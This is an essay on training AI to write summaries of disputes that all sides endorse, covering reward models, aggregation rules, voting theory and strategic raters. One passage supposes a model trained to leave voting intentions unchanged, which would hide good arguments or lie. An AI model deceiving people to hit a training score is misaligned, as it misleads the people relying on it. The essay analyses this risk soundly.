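# Training AI to write summaries of disagreements that every side endorses

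## What it means for every side to endorse a summary

AI systems now write summaries of political and local disagreements, and some researchers judge those summaries by asking the people who disagree. They show a summary to people on each side, ask them all the same question and compare the answers. They can then train a system to write summaries that get better answers. What it means to endorse a summary depends on the question, because agreeing with "I approve of this response" is different from agreeing with "this fairly includes my view."

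Suppose a town council proposes to close Harbour Street, a shopping street, to cars during the day. Parents, cyclists and two café owners support the closure. The owner of a hardware shop, several older residents and most people on Orchard Road, where the traffic would go, oppose it. The council asks an AI system for a short text about the dispute and gets three drafts. The first is brief:

> Everyone who uses Harbour Street wants it to be safe, pleasant and good for local business. Any change should take the needs of the whole community into account.

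The second is longer:

> Supporters of the closure point to children who cross the street on the way to school and to drivers who ignore the speed limit. They expect cafés to gain from outdoor tables. Opponents answer that the hardware shop and the pharmacy depend on customers who drive, that some older residents cannot walk from the nearest car park, and that traffic would move to Orchard Road. The two sides disagree about how much trade comes from customers who drive, and about what the town owes to people who cannot easily walk.

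The third takes a side:

> The council should close Harbour Street. Cars put schoolchildren at risk every day, and shops can arrange deliveries for the few customers who need them.

The brief draft is a consensus statement, which sets out what a group agrees on. The longer draft is an account of the dispute, which reports what each side believes and why, and people can accept it without changing their position. Consensus statements don't have to be as vague as this one. If everyone on Harbour Street wants lorries gone during the school run, a statement to that effect would commit the group to something. Accounts can also be empty, as in "some residents favour the closure, while others have concerns".

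The hardware shop owner can agree with every word of the consensus statement. The account includes his opponents' claims, some of which he thinks are wrong, so he can't agree with all of it, but he can still accept it as a fair report. A reader can also think a summary is fair without finding her own view in it. A woman who opposes the closure because her brother's minibus has to stop at the door may think the account is fair to both camps but notice that it leaves out her reason. A supporter will agree with the one-sided draft and recognise her view in it, but if she is candid, she will admit that it is unfair.

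*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on twenty contested policy issues. Separate questions covered approval, bias, fairness, how well the answer summarised the issue and whether it included the reader's view. The ratings correlated strongly, so raters may not distinguish these qualities as the definitions do. Approval was slightly lower, by under 10% on average, for a balanced answer with a paragraph for each side than for one that argued the rater's own side. But people rated the two about equally fair, with the balanced answer scoring at most 2% lower. One side's judgement that a text is fair is therefore weak evidence of fairness until the other side agrees.

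Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had earlier insisted in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) that surveys ask the narrower question, "does it fairly represent your view, among others?", and not "is this the text you want?" He and his colleagues nevertheless reported their main results for plain approval, having found that the different questions ranked answers similarly. Using approval seems reasonable for comparing texts, but it is riskier for judging how good a text is in absolute terms, because a reader can withhold approval simply because the text includes the other side. One participant objected that "there are not two sides of this coin" when shown a balanced answer on school vouchers.

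### Where the idea comes from

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person who knows only his own side of a case does not know much even about that. He has to meet the opposing arguments "in their most plausible and persuasive form", and Mill thought he should hear them from people who believe them, since his own teachers would present them along with refutations. Mill was advising people on how to hold opinions responsibly, and he gave no method for checking a summary. A second-hand summary is close to what he warned against. Requiring the believers' approval addresses some of his concern, because they can correct the summary even though they don't present the arguments themselves.

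The check comes from psychotherapy. Carl Rogers, an American psychologist, proposed a rule for heated arguments in his half of Rogers and Roethlisberger's *Barriers and Gateways to Communication* (1952, reprinted in 1991). Each speaker must restate what the previous one thinks and feels, "accurately and to that speaker's satisfaction", before making a point of their own. A union could describe management's position in terms that management accepts without conceding anything. Rogers also imagined a neutral group that would visit two hostile countries and summarise each one's views, revising the summary until that country accepted it. The group would then distribute both summaries widely.

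A brief for programmers, *Hackathon categories* (undated), describes nearly the same procedure, with a language model in place of the neutral group. The model interviews two people who disagree, drafts an account of where they differ and what might explain it, shows the draft to each of them separately, and revises it. One difference is that each of the two countries in Rogers's scheme approves only the description of itself. When both descriptions are in one text and each side rates the whole, each side also has to accept the description of the other.

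Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who worked on game theory, applied Rogers's rule to the study of conflict. His book *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) discusses the ethics of debate. In a 1961 paper, quoted in the article *Rogerian argument*, he credited Rogers with the proposal that each opponent state the other's case "to the other's satisfaction" before stating his own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later made a more demanding version famous as the first of "Rapoport's rules", which requires stating the opponent's case so well that he wishes he had put it that way himself. In a note to *Rapoport's Rules*, Dennett says the wording is his own, based on his memory of letters that now seem to be lost.

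Rapoport's next step was to look for the circumstances in which the opponent is right. This goes beyond describing the dispute, because the speaker has to concede something. Even the first step is hard to practise. *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), a reply in the same journal issue, accepts the principles where their assumptions hold but says Rapoport had just fallen far short of them in his treatment of his critic's paper.

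In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's proposal that a machine should try to pass for a human in conversation. Someone writes as if he held the other side's view, and people who really hold it try to pick him out from a set of genuine believers. If they cannot, he passes. The judges make a guess that is right or wrong instead of saying whether they are satisfied, so their dislike of the writer is less likely to affect the result. *Project ideas* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that developers train AI systems to pass this test for many different people, so that a user could check at any time what people with different views would think of an argument.

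Caplan's standard and Mill's can lead to different summaries. Most opponents of the Harbour Street closure may want to park outside the shops, while the strongest objection concerns residents who cannot walk far. A writer who follows Caplan and imitates typical opponents will write about parking, while one who follows Mill will write about access, and some opponents will not recognise their own view in that summary.

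Wikipedia's editors had to turn the idea into a rule for texts with thousands of authors. In the original statement of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, its co-founder Jimmy Wales asked for articles on which "both supporters and opponents can agree". He added that complete agreement was impossible, because some ideologues will accept only a forceful statement of their own view. Under the longer policy that followed, editors were to characterise disputes without joining them, and to practise "writing for the enemy", which meant adding the other side's best published arguments and stating them sympathetically. An early test was the abortion article, which advocates had used to trade barbs until editors replaced the exchange with a description of each position and its strengths and weaknesses.

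The drafters of that policy held that all the major participants in a dispute could read a fair text and agree that it presented their views sympathetically and as completely as the context allowed. The later wording that Stray quotes replaces "sympathetically" with "accurately". The drafters wrote that whether such texts are possible is an empirical question, not a philosophical one. Stray accepts this and reasons that a survey can therefore answer it.

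Someone still has to decide who the major participants are. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and helped draft its early neutrality policy, argues in *Revive the original neutrality policy* (2025) that the project has abandoned that policy. Editors now represent the "significant views" that appear in "reliable sources", and Sanger objects that people with different worldviews disagree about which views and sources those are. He is right that choosing them settles part of the dispute in advance. But the early policy was selective too. It covered "significant, published" theories and gave them room in proportion to their support "among experts on the subject, or among the concerned parties". The room a theory gets can therefore depend on which of those groups is counted. Over Harbour Street, for example, traffic engineers would divide quite differently from residents.

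Sanger is more convincing about articles that state one side's position as fact, since people on the other side would plainly not endorse them. It is a separate question whether an encyclopedia, or an AI, should have to give every group a text it would endorse. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and he is unsure whether a text on the shape of the earth needs to present two sides.

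### Why no text satisfies everyone

Even a careful account will strike some readers as slanted. In what psychologists call the hostile media effect, partisans on opposite sides each think the same even-handed report is biased against them. Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper described the effect in 1985, after showing pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same American television reports on the 1982 massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the coverage favoured the other side.

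Both sides can read a summary correctly and still think that its equal treatment is generous to the other side. The hardware shop owner sees his livelihood given the same space as some café tables, while a parent reading the same paragraph sees a child's safety weighed against parking. A revision that pleases one will tend to annoy the other. This limits how much endorsement a text can get from both sides at once, and the limit is lower when people feel more strongly.

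It is hard to predict how low approval will be for even the best summary. For the question of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, Stray guessed that the best possible answer might win the approval of only 20% of each side. The results looked more encouraging when he and his colleagues later tested twenty American policy issues. They found that every issue had at least one answer that averaged above 0.60 with both sides, on a scale from 0 to 1, though averages above 0.70 were rare. These results can't be compared directly with Stray's guess, because an average rating is not a share of people. The raters were also paid survey participants who did not know which model had written the text, and activists reading a summary of their own dispute might be less forgiving.

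Complaints from both sides don't prove that a text is balanced, though editors sometimes treat them as proof. Partisans tend to see even balanced coverage as biased against them (the hostile media effect), so a balanced text can draw complaints from both sides, but so can a bad one. The only way to tell the two apart is to try other texts and see whether any gets more approval from every side. Stray's proposed target, maximum equal approval, is based on this idea and is roughly the highest approval that the sides can reach together.

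### What endorsement is good for

The most ambitious hope is for a source of information that both sides trust. Stray and colleagues take their argument for neutrality from mediation, where its purpose is to keep both parties' confidence in the process. They would rather have some widely trusted AI models than a separate one for each hostile camp. They do not think every AI should be neutral. They also concede that a mediator with close ties to the conflict sometimes succeeds, so trust may not require neutrality.

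Endorsement by every side doesn't guarantee that a summary is true either. Stray argues that a side which cares about accuracy will reject a text that omits important evidence or contains bad reasoning, so the best-endorsed answers should also be fairly rigorous. This argument applies to errors that hurt a side's case. If both sides in the Harbour Street dispute wrongly believe that the street carries ten thousand cars a day, neither has a reason to object to the figure.

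Another hope is that people will argue better once each side has heard its case put properly. Rogers thought that if unions and managers could state each other's case this way, a reasonable solution would almost surely follow. John Gabarro, a Harvard Business School professor whose commentary accompanied the 1991 reprint, found him too optimistic, because understanding can improve a negotiation but cannot by itself resolve a conflict. Gabarro's more modest claim is easier to believe. The account of Harbour Street shows that the sides disagree partly about how much trade arrives by car, which somebody could check by counting, but it will not settle what the town owes to people who cannot walk far.

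Endorsement also has a more practical appeal for developers, because it gives them something to measure. They can check a model's arithmetic against the right answer and its code by running it, but they have no answer key for a summary of the Harbour Street dispute.

### How a model learns from people's ratings

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. A first round of training on an enormous body of writing sets the billions of adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. The model can then continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to produce a fair account of a dispute rather than a slogan.

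The simplest way to train a model to write these summaries is to fine-tune it on examples. Developers collect cases that each pair an input, such as forty residents' comments, with a summary that a good writer made from them. The training program calculates the probability the model gave each word of that summary, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make those words more probable. After many such steps, the model has learned to imitate the example summaries, but the examples don't show which summaries the residents would have rejected.

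People can rate summaries, but collecting ratings is slow and expensive, and training may require many thousands of them. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. In a common version, they show people pairs of texts, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the reward model until the preferred texts tend to get higher scores. If two scores differ by *d*, the predicted probability that a rater picks the higher-scoring text is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when they differ by 1.

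Developers need to predict how each side, or even each person, would rate a summary, and they need some rule for combining those predictions. A reward model for an average rater would be unsuitable because, if two thirds of the raters want Harbour Street closed, it will favour texts that lean toward closure. Stray thinks separate predictions are feasible because language models already mimic human political judgements quite well. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, uses predictions for individual people.

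Once developers have a reward model, they can leave the writing model unchanged, have it produce several drafts, and keep the one with the highest score. Or they can change the writing model through reinforcement learning. In each of many rounds, the model writes several summaries of the same comments, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the word choices behind high scores more probable and those behind low scores less probable. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because a reward model's predictions become unreliable for texts unlike those its raters saw.

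Training a model on a badly chosen score can do harm, even when the goal sounds safe. Stray considers a model trained to have no effect on how people intend to vote. Such a model would try to keep people from changing their minds, if necessary by hiding good arguments or lying. Using endorsement as the score also has problems. If the score measures only agreement, a model that writes about Harbour Street will drift toward the two sentences about a safe and pleasant street, because nobody can object to them. And once the hardware shop owner knows that ratings affect the text, he may reject an account he thinks is fair, hoping that the next draft will favour him.

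## Theory: turning each side's approval into one score

Training requires a single score for each summary, but a dispute with two sides produces two scores, one for each side's approval. Any rule for combining them involves a judgement about fairness, because it determines how much of one side's approval to give up for more of the other's.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues propose a two-step rule. They write *x* for a user's request, *y* for a possible answer, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the two sides' approval of that answer. Each score can be the share of a side that approves or the side's average rating. Their experiments used the average rating on a five-point scale, where "strongly disagree" counted as 0, "disagree" as 0.25, and so on up to 1. An average can hide a split within a side, since a score of 0.5 could mean that everyone was neutral or that half the side loved the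 answer and half hated it.

The first step throws out every text that wastes approval, meaning that some other text would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The texts that remain form the Pareto frontier. The second step chooses the frontier text whose scores are most nearly equal:

*y*\* = the text on the frontier with the smallest *f*(*s*₁, *s*₂)

Here *f* measures imbalance. Stray and colleagues consider three versions:

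- the difference, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|
- the ratio, |log(*s*₁/*s*₂)|, which is zero when the scores are equal and is as large for 0.2 against 0.4 as for 0.4 against 0.8
- maximin, −min(*s*₁, *s*₂), which is smallest when the less satisfied side is as satisfied as possible

In theory, all three lead to the same text. The frontier slopes downwards on a graph of the two scores, because raising one side's score along it always lowers the other's. If the frontier has no gaps, and some texts on it suit side 1 better while others suit side 2 better, it must cross the diagonal line where the scores are equal. It crosses only once, because if two texts were on the diagonal, the higher one would be better for both sides and the lower one would not be on the frontier. If the crossing is at 0.65, every other frontier text gives one side more than 0.65 and the other less, so it has a larger difference, a more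 unequal ratio and a lower minimum.

Stray and colleagues expect the frontier to be nearly continuous, because a writer can vary a text in countless small ways that each shift approval a little. But researchers can survey people about only a few texts, and there may be none on the diagonal. Even then, among the frontier texts that suit side 1 better, all three measures give the highest score to the one nearest the diagonal, and the same is true among those that suit side 2 better. The measures can differ only in which of these two texts they score higher.

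### Four texts and five answers

In this invented example, side 1 makes up 20% of the people, side 2 makes up 80%, and researchers have tested four texts.

| Text | Side 1 | Side 2 | Difference | Lower score | Plain mean | Mean weighted 20 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
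| D | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

If researchers choose only by the smallest difference, they will pick C, even though both sides prefer A and B. That means valuing equality even when it makes everyone worse off. Limiting the choice to texts on the frontier prevents this by excluding C. Of the remaining texts, B has the smallest difference and the most even ratio. The reason for choosing B is that neither side should be able to say the text belongs to the other.

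Maximin compares the texts by their lower score and picks A, whose 0.60 from side 2 is the highest. It does not penalize A for side 1's higher approval. The plain mean also picks A, because A has the most total approval. If another text scored 1.00 and 0.52, the plain mean would pick that text, while maximin would still pick A. The weighted mean picks D because it counts people instead of sides, and four fifths of the people like D very much.

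The choice between A and B is the hard one. Moving from A to B lowers side 1's approval by 0.35 and raises side 2's by only 0.05. Stray and colleagues defend equal approval partly by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. But someone who did not know which side she would be on would choose A, where the less satisfied side gets 0.60 instead of 0.55 and the more satisfied side gets 0.90 instead of 0.65. Stray and colleagues also write that maximising equal approval maximises the minimum, which is true where the frontier crosses the diagonal but false of B. Stray's earlier description of the target, the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, also fits A better.

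A defender of B has to argue that the gap itself is harmful, perhaps because people distrust a text that their opponents like much more than they do. That is a plausible claim about how people react, but it would need testing.

Writing more texts is usually better than settling this argument. If a frontier without gaps runs through A and B, it crosses the diagonal somewhere between 0.60 and 0.65. A text at that point would have a higher minimum than A and a smaller difference than B. So when the measures rank two texts differently, researchers know roughly where to look for a better one.

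The measures disagreed little in the data that Stray and colleagues collected, which had eight answers to each request. Across twenty issues, each type of answer won the same number of times under the difference as under the ratio, and maximin changed the tally by one issue. This was largely because the balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the issues and close to the diagonal. The choice of measure could matter more where no draft does so well.

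### Welfare functions

Economists have long had formulas for combining many people's satisfaction into one number, which they call social welfare functions. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used a family of them to choose consensus statements for small groups. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the predicted agreement of *n* people with a statement, its welfare is

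*W* = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much the formula penalises inequality. At α = 0 it is the ordinary mean, which is the utilitarian choice. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, so it is replaced by the *n*th root of the product of all the scores. This version is named after the mathematician John Nash. It penalises very low scores heavily, because one score near zero pulls the whole product down. As α grows without limit, only the least satisfied person's score matters, which is maximin again, the Rawlsian choice.

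If each side in the invented example counts as one person, A wins at every value of α, however much weight the score gives the worse-off side. B wins only if the score penalizes the gap between the sides for its own sake.

Bakker and colleagues, however, applied the formula to individuals, which changes its meaning. A mean over individuals gives the larger side more weight, as the 20 to 80 mean does. A minimum over individuals protects the smaller side, but it also gives great influence to a single person who dislikes everything, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. Both versions assume that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's, which is doubtful when some people rarely give high marks.

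In a separate test, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the welfare functions in either average or minimum reported agreement. For each selection, the model had written sixteen drafts. If those drafts were very similar, the functions would have selected similar ones, so the result does not show that the choice of function is unimportant in general.

Even a fair rule can only choose among texts that a model has already written, such as the sixteen drafts. Blair and Larson (2025) argue in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* that this gives the model control of the agenda. They instead use the welfare function to guide the writing itself. A language model represents each participant, for instance by having that person's opinion in its instructions. The participant's score for a statement is the sum of the log probabilities that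 this model gives to the statement's words. A search program then builds the statement one word at a time, looking for the version with the highest score for the worst-served participant. They report that this improved the worst case compared with other methods, including the Habermas Machine.

The model keeps some control, because a general language model still proposes the words that the search considers. The score also favors short statements unless something corrects for length, which is a weakness when writing consensus statements. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so adding a word cannot raise the sum. The probability that a model gives to a sentence is also at best a rough guide to whether a person would approve of it.

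Blair and Larson's second method draws a statement at random, with probabilities chosen to maximise the product of the participants' expected scores. They prove that no group could take its proportional share of the probability and use it to make some members better off and none worse off. In a small simulation, groups could improve on a uniformly random choice and on the utilitarian one, but not on this lottery. Although the lottery is fair before the draw, a town council would still have to publish the one statement drawn, which might suit one camp much better than the other.

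### Ranked voting

Voting theory uses only the order in which people rank the drafts, which avoids comparing how strongly different people feel. The Habermas Machine predicts each participant's ranking and combines the rankings using the Schulze method.

The method starts by comparing the drafts in pairs. Suppose nine residents of Harbour Street rank three drafts, P, Q and R. Four of them rank P first, then Q, then R. Two rank them Q, R, P, and three rank them R, P, Q. P beats Q by 7 to 2, Q beats R by 6 to 3, and R beats P by 5 to 4, so every draft loses to another. The Schulze method resolves such cycles by comparing chains of victories. *Split Cycle* (2020) defines the strength of a chain as the margin of its weakest victory. The chain from P through Q to R has margins of 5 and 3, so its strength is 3, while R's direct victory over P has a strength of only 1. P also has the stronger chain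 against Q, at 5 to 1, so P wins.

A language model can easily write five versions of one idea. If each resident had a single vote, those versions would split the idea's support, and a less popular draft could win. The Schulze method is independent of clones, as *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) proves. If every voter ranks several similar drafts next to one another, adding or removing copies cannot change which of the other drafts wins, or whether one of the copies does. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) describes the method as one of very few that are both independent of clones and monotonic, meaning that a winning draft cannot lose because some voters moved it up.

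This protection may not cover drafts that look like copies to a programmer, because a one-word difference can lead a voter to rank another draft between them, and then they are not clones. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that the Schulze method lacks a stricter form of independence of clones, which two other voting methods have because they count in rounds. Participants may therefore find it hard to see for themselves that extra copies make no difference under Schulze.

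Rankings are also a poor tool for balancing two sides. If everyone ranks texts A to D by their own side's scores, D beats each of the others by 80 to 20, and the Schulze method always elects a draft that wins all its pairwise contests. If the sides were the same size, any two frontier texts would tie because each side would prefer a different one, and the method would have no basis for choosing between them. The method works best when a group's disagreements don't split it into fixed sides, and it gives a small, united side no special protection.

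### Several statements in place of one

Every rule so far returns a single text. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. Each large enough group of like-minded people should find its view in one of the statements.

Their procedure uses two kinds of query to a language model. In a discriminative query, the model is asked how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement. In a generative query, it is given a set of people and a number *r*, and asked for the statement that maximises the *r*th highest rating among them. Setting *r* to the size of the set maximises the lowest rating, while setting it to 1 means the statement only has to please one person.

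Suppose five statements are meant to represent 100 people, so each should represent 20. The procedure first picks the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It adds this statement to the slate, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the process with the other 80 until the slate has five statements.

If the model answers perfectly, the slate satisfies what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. This means there is a way to assign each of the *n* people to one of the *k* statements, with about *n*/*k* people per statement, so that no group of at least *n*/*k* people would all rate the same alternative statement θ or higher while all rating their assigned statements below θ. The alternative can be any text, including a statement nobody has written.

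Suppose such a group exists, and consider the first member the procedure sets aside. The whole group was still waiting until then, so there was a statement that at least *n*/*k* of the remaining people would rate θ or higher. The generative query must have found a statement at least as good by that measure. Everyone set aside with that statement, including the first member, therefore rated it θ or higher, which contradicts the group's complaint.

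A model can read only so much text at once, so it may not be able to read the opinions of everyone in a large town in a single query. Fish and colleagues prove that if each query covers too few people, no procedure can guarantee representation, because statements that suit a handful of people can hide the ones with broad support. But the proof relies on contrived opinions. If people's views have some structure, such as differing along three main dimensions, a random sample of people is enough, and the sample size needed does not grow with the population.

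The guarantee also assumes that the model answers perfectly, so Fish and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked 100 Americans for their views on abortion and had them rate five example statements from 0 to 6. When GPT-4o predicted a rating it had not seen, it was off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it predicted which was higher 87% of the time. It was worse at finding people who might agree with each other, so the researchers used a clustering program for that and GPT-4o to write the statements.

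The resulting slate had three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. A fresh sample of 100 people rated all five, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". The largest group with a complaint that the researchers could find had five members, far short of the necessary 20.

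A much simpler method produced results almost as good. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the responses and asked for five representative statements, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings. The largest group with a complaint had nine members. On this topic, most of the benefit seems to come from offering five statements instead of one.

Allowing several statements also removes some of the pressure towards vagueness. Fish and colleagues considered letting people draw satisfaction from the whole slate, but concluded that this would produce vague, inoffensive statements. They therefore count only how well one statement captures a person's entire view. The drawback is that each group approves only the description of itself, like the two countries in Rogers's scheme, and nobody has to accept anything their opponents say. A slate can supply the parts of an account of the dispute, but high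 ratings for the parts do not show that both sides would accept the whole.

A sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit. A group that makes up a tenth of the people controls a tenth of the words, and it can complain only about statements short enough to fit in that share. In the paper's example, nine out of ten people hold one opinion and the other person holds the opposite one. Two statements of equal length would represent everybody but suggest an even split, so the new rule gives nine tenths of the space to the larger group.

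Giving each side space in proportion to its support makes sense for a summary of public opinion, but it suits an account of a dispute less well, because the strength of an argument does not depend on how many people hold it. If a tenth of the residents opposed the Harbour Street closure, a tenth of the text might not be enough to state their case, and they would have good reason to call it unfair. A balanced answer gives both cases equal space, however many people support each.

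Boehmer and colleagues also allow for mistakes by the model. If the model's predicted ratings are off by at most one point and it makes no other errors, the slate leaves no group with a statement more than two points worse than one it could have had. They prove that no procedure can guarantee a smaller gap. They tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' proposals for the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE had the highest average rating on all four datasets, and its lead over four simpler methods was statistically significant in 14 of 16 comparisons.

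Those ratings came from GPT-4o, though, not from people. GPT-4o also wrote the slates and, with different instructions, predicted the ratings that guided them. Boehmer and colleagues note that the two sets of predictions correlate only weakly, which they take as a sign that the sets are independent. The weak correlation also means that at least one set poorly reflects what people think. The abortion study is better evidence because real people rated its slate.

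### Who counts as a side

Every rule that compares sides requires people to be sorted into sides first. Stray and colleagues do this separately for each issue, using people's answers to a standard survey question, such as whether abortion should be legal. Sorting by party would have been a poor substitute, because most of their participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers across four issues, and views on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the usual left–right division.

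A single question still groups together people who differ. Someone who would allow abortion in every case is on the same side as someone who would allow it in most. In the Harbour Street dispute, the woman whose brother's minibus stops at the door is on the same side as people who want to park near the shops. If people like her are far outnumbered by those who want parking, a text that leaves out her reason can still get a high average score from the opponents.

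The definition extends to three or more sides, but "most nearly equal" then needs a more exact meaning, because two texts can have the same gap between the most and least satisfied sides and still treat the side in the middle quite differently. Surveys also limit the number of groups, and Stray thinks it may be practical to consider as few as three to five.

The AI will therefore leave out some positions, and Stray regards this as perhaps the most difficult part of his proposal. He would let the cut-off vary with the context, so the AI might usually leave out flat-earth arguments but include them for a user who believes them, or when a public decision depends on them. He concedes that someone could abuse this by planting material in the training data to make a fringe view look popular. Stray and colleagues would also exclude some positions, such as imminent incitement to violence, however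 many people held them.

To avoid choosing the sides by hand, they suggest a method from *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (Aziz, Lee and colleagues, 2023). It treats each person's opinions as a point in space, so that people who think alike are close together, and selects *k* points as representatives. Any tightly packed group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population is entitled to a representative nearby, and larger groups to more. Nobody has to name the groups beforehand. If there are 11 representatives, 10,000 people at one point should get ten and 1,000 people at another should get one. Aziz and colleagues show that some earlier definitions of fairness would allow the reverse, because they depend only on each person's distance from the nearest representative.

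This decides who counts with a rule about people, which Stray and colleagues see as its merit. But the difficulty is now in choosing *k* and a measure of distance between opinions. If surveys can handle only three to five sides, the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a fifth to a third of the population. The residents who cannot walk far from a car park are probably a much smaller group. A method that only counts people also ignores how much each person has at stake.

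This way of choosing sides can also conflict with the aim of giving them equal weight. If each of the 11 representatives stood for a side, the larger group would have ten nearly identical sides. Under maximin this does no harm, because ten copies of a score have the same minimum as one. But a mean over the 11 would give the larger group ten elevenths of the weight, which would bring back majority rule. Merging the copies or choosing a scoring rule that ignores them would avoid this problem.

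### Unequal power

Equal approval gives both sides the same weight even when one has far more money, influence or legal protection. Stray and colleagues give three replies to a well-known objection to this kind of formal equality, that treating unequal parties alike helps to keep them unequal.

They point out that the less powerful group is often a minority. Weighting each side's approval equally makes each member of the smaller side count for more, which helps the less powerful group when it is the smaller one. But in a dispute over rents, tenants may greatly outnumber landlords, and equal weighting then gives each landlord more weight than each tenant.

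Another reply is that an AI that favoured one side, even the weaker one, would probably lose the other's trust. This is the most persuasive of the three replies, but it justifies equal approval only for a source trying to serve everyone.

Stray and his colleagues add that the sides often disagree about which of them has more power. A developer who wanted to correct for power would first have to settle that dispute, and the side that lost would have a new reason to distrust the result. They prefer to start by counting each side's approval equally. Stray bases this on equal respect for the people who hold the opinions, which doesn't require thinking the opinions are equally good. They allow that one side's approval should perhaps count for more in some situations, but leave open how to recognise those situations.

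## Theory and simulation: raters who answer strategically

People who know how a developer will use their ratings may have a reason to give false ones. Suppose a developer uses maximin, which ranks each text by the approval of its less satisfied side. If everyone is honest, text X scores 0.9 from side 1 and 0.5 from side 2, while text Y scores 0.7 from both. Y wins because its lower score is 0.7 and X's is 0.5. But side 1 prefers X and can make it win by reporting 0.4 for Y. Side 2 can then make Y win again by reporting 0.3 for X.

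| Reports | X, side 1 | X, side 2 | Y, side 1 | Y, side 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides honest | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Y |
| Side 1 marks down Y | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | X |
| Side 2 marks down X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Y |

Y wins again, but the scores no longer measure opinion. Anyone reading the last row would think that neither text gets more than 0.4 from both sides, when Y really gets 0.7. Side 1 could then report 0.2 for Y, side 2 could report 0.1 for X, and the two sides could keep lowering their scores until they reach zero. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn that side 1 dislikes texts it finds acceptable, and the error would carry over to other disputes.

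Maximum equal approval has the same weakness. If the developer picks the frontier text with the smallest difference in approval between the sides, side 1 can get its favourite chosen by underrating it. For example, when side 1 reports 0.5 for X and 0.4 for Y, X looks perfectly balanced while Y looks unbalanced.

One rater who answers strategically has little effect when each score averages many people's ratings. To bring side 1's average for Y from 0.7 to below 0.5, about 29% of its members would have to report zero. In a group of five, where the rule protects the least satisfied person, a single rating can decide the result.

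### Three kinds of false answer

The simplest strategy is to withhold approval, as when the hardware shop owner rejects an account he thinks is fair. This is hard to detect because sincere disapproval produces the same rating. Stray and colleagues found that conservatives' approval of AI answers on abortion dropped by 26% when the answer presented both sides instead of theirs alone. They attribute such large drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. Those raters had nothing to gain by lying. A town council that saw a similar drop in its own consultation could not tell from the ratings whether the disapproval was sincere.

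People can also misstate their opinion to the mediator. The Habermas Machine uses what each participant has written to predict how they would rank the drafts. A resident who would accept a closure in the mornings could therefore write that she opposes any closure, expecting a compromise closer to what she wants. She doesn't need to rate anything falsely, because the predictions will already be wrong in her favour.

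An organised group can also pose as members of another side, because surveys usually sort people by their own answers, which nobody checks. Suppose each side in the example has 100 raters. If members of side 1 withhold approval from Y, 29 of them are needed to make X win. But 21 are enough if they claim to belong to side 2 and give X the top rating and Y zero. Side 2's average then becomes 0.587 for X and 0.579 for Y, and X wins. This also leaves a more misleading record, because side 2 now seems to prefer X.

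### What voting theory rules out

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that almost no voting rule has this property, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975. Their theorem covers rules that take everyone's ranking of the options and return exactly one winner without chance. It assumes that at least three options can win and that people may hold any ranking. Under those conditions, either one fixed person always decides the result, or somebody can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" as a purely technical term for any such misreport.

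Gibbard's version also covers rules that use grades, so replacing rankings with approval scores does not avoid the problem. However, the theorem doesn't establish how often a rater could gain by answering strategically, or whether the rater would know enough to do it. Side 1 could plan its move only by guessing that side 2 would give X about 0.5, and keeping the ratings secret until the end would make that guess harder.

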